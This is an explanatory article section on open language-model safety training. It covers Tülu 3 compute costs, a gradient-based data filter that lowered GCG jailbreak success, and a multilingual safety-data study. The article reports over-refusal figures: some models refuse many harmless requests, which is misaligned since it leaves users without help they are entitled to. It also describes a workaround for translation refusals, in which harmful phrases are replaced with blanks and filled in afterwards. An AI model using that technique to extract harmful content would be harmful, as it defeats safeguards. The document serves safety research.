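### What does the infrastructure cost?

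Lambert and colleagues reported how many H100s, Nvidia's standard training chip at the time, each final run used and for how long. Multiplying the two gives GPU-hours:

| Stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 192 | 3,200 |
| Preference tuning | 80 | 1,216 |
| Reward model | 72 | Not reported |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 |

The reinforcement learning stage of the 405B model took 256 chips for 46 hours, or 11,776 GPU-hours, more than all the reported 70B runs combined. The run was short because the team stopped it when its computing budget ran out. These totals exclude the experiments behind each final run, which probably used far more compute.

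Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to write fresh answers throughout training, and a lot of memory because several models must be loaded at once. RLVR uses three models, and a reward model would add a fourth. The three are the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model for the drift penalty, and a model that predicts future reward.

If reinforcement learning with a reward model also took 14 times as many GPU-hours as DPO at 70B, one run would take about 17,000. For its smaller comparison, the team listed four values for the drift penalty and two for the learning-rate warm-up. Trying all eight combinations at 70B would take about 136,000 GPU-hours, nearly 19 times the total in the table. This is a rough extrapolation from one comparison, but it shows why a non-profit laboratory would choose DPO and a large company would not have to.

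The software is much less of an obstacle, since Lambert and colleagues published code that runs reinforcement learning at 405B. They also published some of the practical knowledge that developers usually keep to themselves. For example, they noticed that models trained in their own framework did worse than models trained elsewhere, and traced most of the problem to how a widely used library averaged errors. Suppose two examples have $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total errors $l_1$ and $l_2$. Processed together or separately, they gave different results:

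$$\frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The left-hand formula weights every token equally, and the right-hand formula weights every example equally. This could matter for safety because refusals tend to be short. A 20-token refusal in a batch with a 980-token essay gets 2% of the weight under the first formula and 50% under the second. The team found that weighting tokens equally generally worked better, but did not report the effect on refusals. Closed developers have presumably solved many such problems without publishing the solutions.

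### Can public data alone improve the recipe?

Two studies from 2026 made openly documented models safer by changing only the training data and using public material, which suggests that public knowledge could achieve more than Tülu 3 did.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) removed examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, building on earlier findings that harmless-looking data can weaken safety. He, Xia and Henderson, for example, found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples chosen for this effect raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

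The method looks at an example's gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would push the model's weights. It has four steps:

1. Compute a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples, using a small model (Qwen 3 0.6B) and only its last four blocks of layers. Each layer's gradient shrinks to two short lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$.
2. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.
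3. Score each training example by how closely its gradient matches those of the unsafe answers, adding up over layers $\ell$: $s = \sum_\ell (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$. In practice, the comparison is with the centres of clusters of unsafe answers.
4. Remove the 20% of examples with the highest scores, and train on the rest.

The first step took about an hour on eight chips. The researchers call the filtered dataset SafeTulu. They used GCG, the gradient-based attack, to test models trained on it. For comparison, they also tried removing either a random 20% or the 20% that a language model rated least safe. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. Lower is better for both.

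| Model | GCG, all data | GCG, random removal | GCG, judge's removal | GCG, SafeTulu | OR-Bench, all data | OR-Bench, SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 70.9 | 67.1 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 68.6 | 66.5 |

The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen, where the absolute fall was 10.7 points. The gain is consistent across the models. Removal by the judge did almost nothing for the three smallest models, so whatever SafeTulu removed must have looked harmless. Results on ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, also improved for all four models, but the improvements for Qwen and the 8B Llama are within the variation between training runs, as are all the changes in over-refusal.

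It is less clear why the method works. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, twice the overall rate, and some of these were refusals. Reddy and colleagues print one that is a bare apology in response to an obviously harmful request. The example they kept for contrast includes an explanation and suggests a legal alternative. Perhaps the filter partly picks out harmful topics regardless of the answer, or perhaps curt refusals teach little. Attacks succeeded less often after training with about 40,000 fewer safety examples, which suggests that the models were not vulnerable simply because they had seen too few refusals.

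Elsewhere, the filter more often removed simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and solutions containing failed program runs. Reddy and colleagues speculate that direct answers reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't shown this. They also tested only SFT, without the later stages in which Tülu 3 lost much of its jailbreak resistance.

### What happens when developers add safety data in other languages?

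Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, added data instead. Ai2's six tests are almost entirely in English, so they miss a serious weakness in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 200 plain HarmBench requests in English, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, whose recipe is private, gave unsafe answers to about 0.4% of requests in both cases.

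Multilingual safety data is hard to produce because well-trained models refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues got around this by replacing the dangerous phrases with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal drug. A model then translates the harmless-looking template and fills in the blanks. Harmful fillers produce an attack, and innocent fillers produce a harmless request with nearly the same wording. The team expanded 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix into 44 languages, holding back 500 of them for testing. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, not GPT-4o, to generate both the multilingual prompts and the training answers.

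They then trained four finished assistants on this data with SFT and DPO. The table shows percentages before and after. They measured attack success and refusals of matched harmless requests on the multilingual HarmBench prompts, none of which were in the training data.

| Model | Attack success | Matched harmless requests refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
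| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 49.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 34.6 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 38.4 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 24.8 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell for every model, and also in languages missing from the training data. Olmo 3 refused seven times as many of the matched harmless requests as before, while the Apertus models refused fewer. All four models got worse at mathematics, which Neuwinger and colleagues attribute partly to the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed that the "harmless" requests were harmless only 65% of the time. The tests also used the same template method as the training data, which probably makes the trained models look better than they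 are.

Preference tuning affected Olmo 3 differently than Tülu 3. SFT alone cut the attack success rate on Olmo 3 to 4.3% but raised refusals of matched harmless requests to 28.4%. DPO then lowered both, to 2.9% and 19.8%. Its preference pairs came from the safety corpus, so training on them would tend to preserve refusals of harmful requests. This supports the view that Tülu 3's losses came from what its preference data rewarded, not from preference tuning itself.

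The "before" figures also include an outside test of over-refusal, which Ai2's own held-out tests lacked, and Olmo 3 did poorly on it. On OR-Bench, Olmo 3 7B refused 52.5% of prompts, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4.6%. Part of that 48-point gap reflects a flaw in the test, since Neuwinger and colleagues' judge rated about 20% of OR-Bench prompts as genuinely harmful. If that estimate is right, Llama answered at least three quarters of the prompts it should have refused, and Olmo refused at least 40% of the ones it should have answered. The SafeTulu models, which were fine-tuned only on the Tülu 3 SFT data, refused 51% to 67%, so the over-refusal may come from the public safety data.
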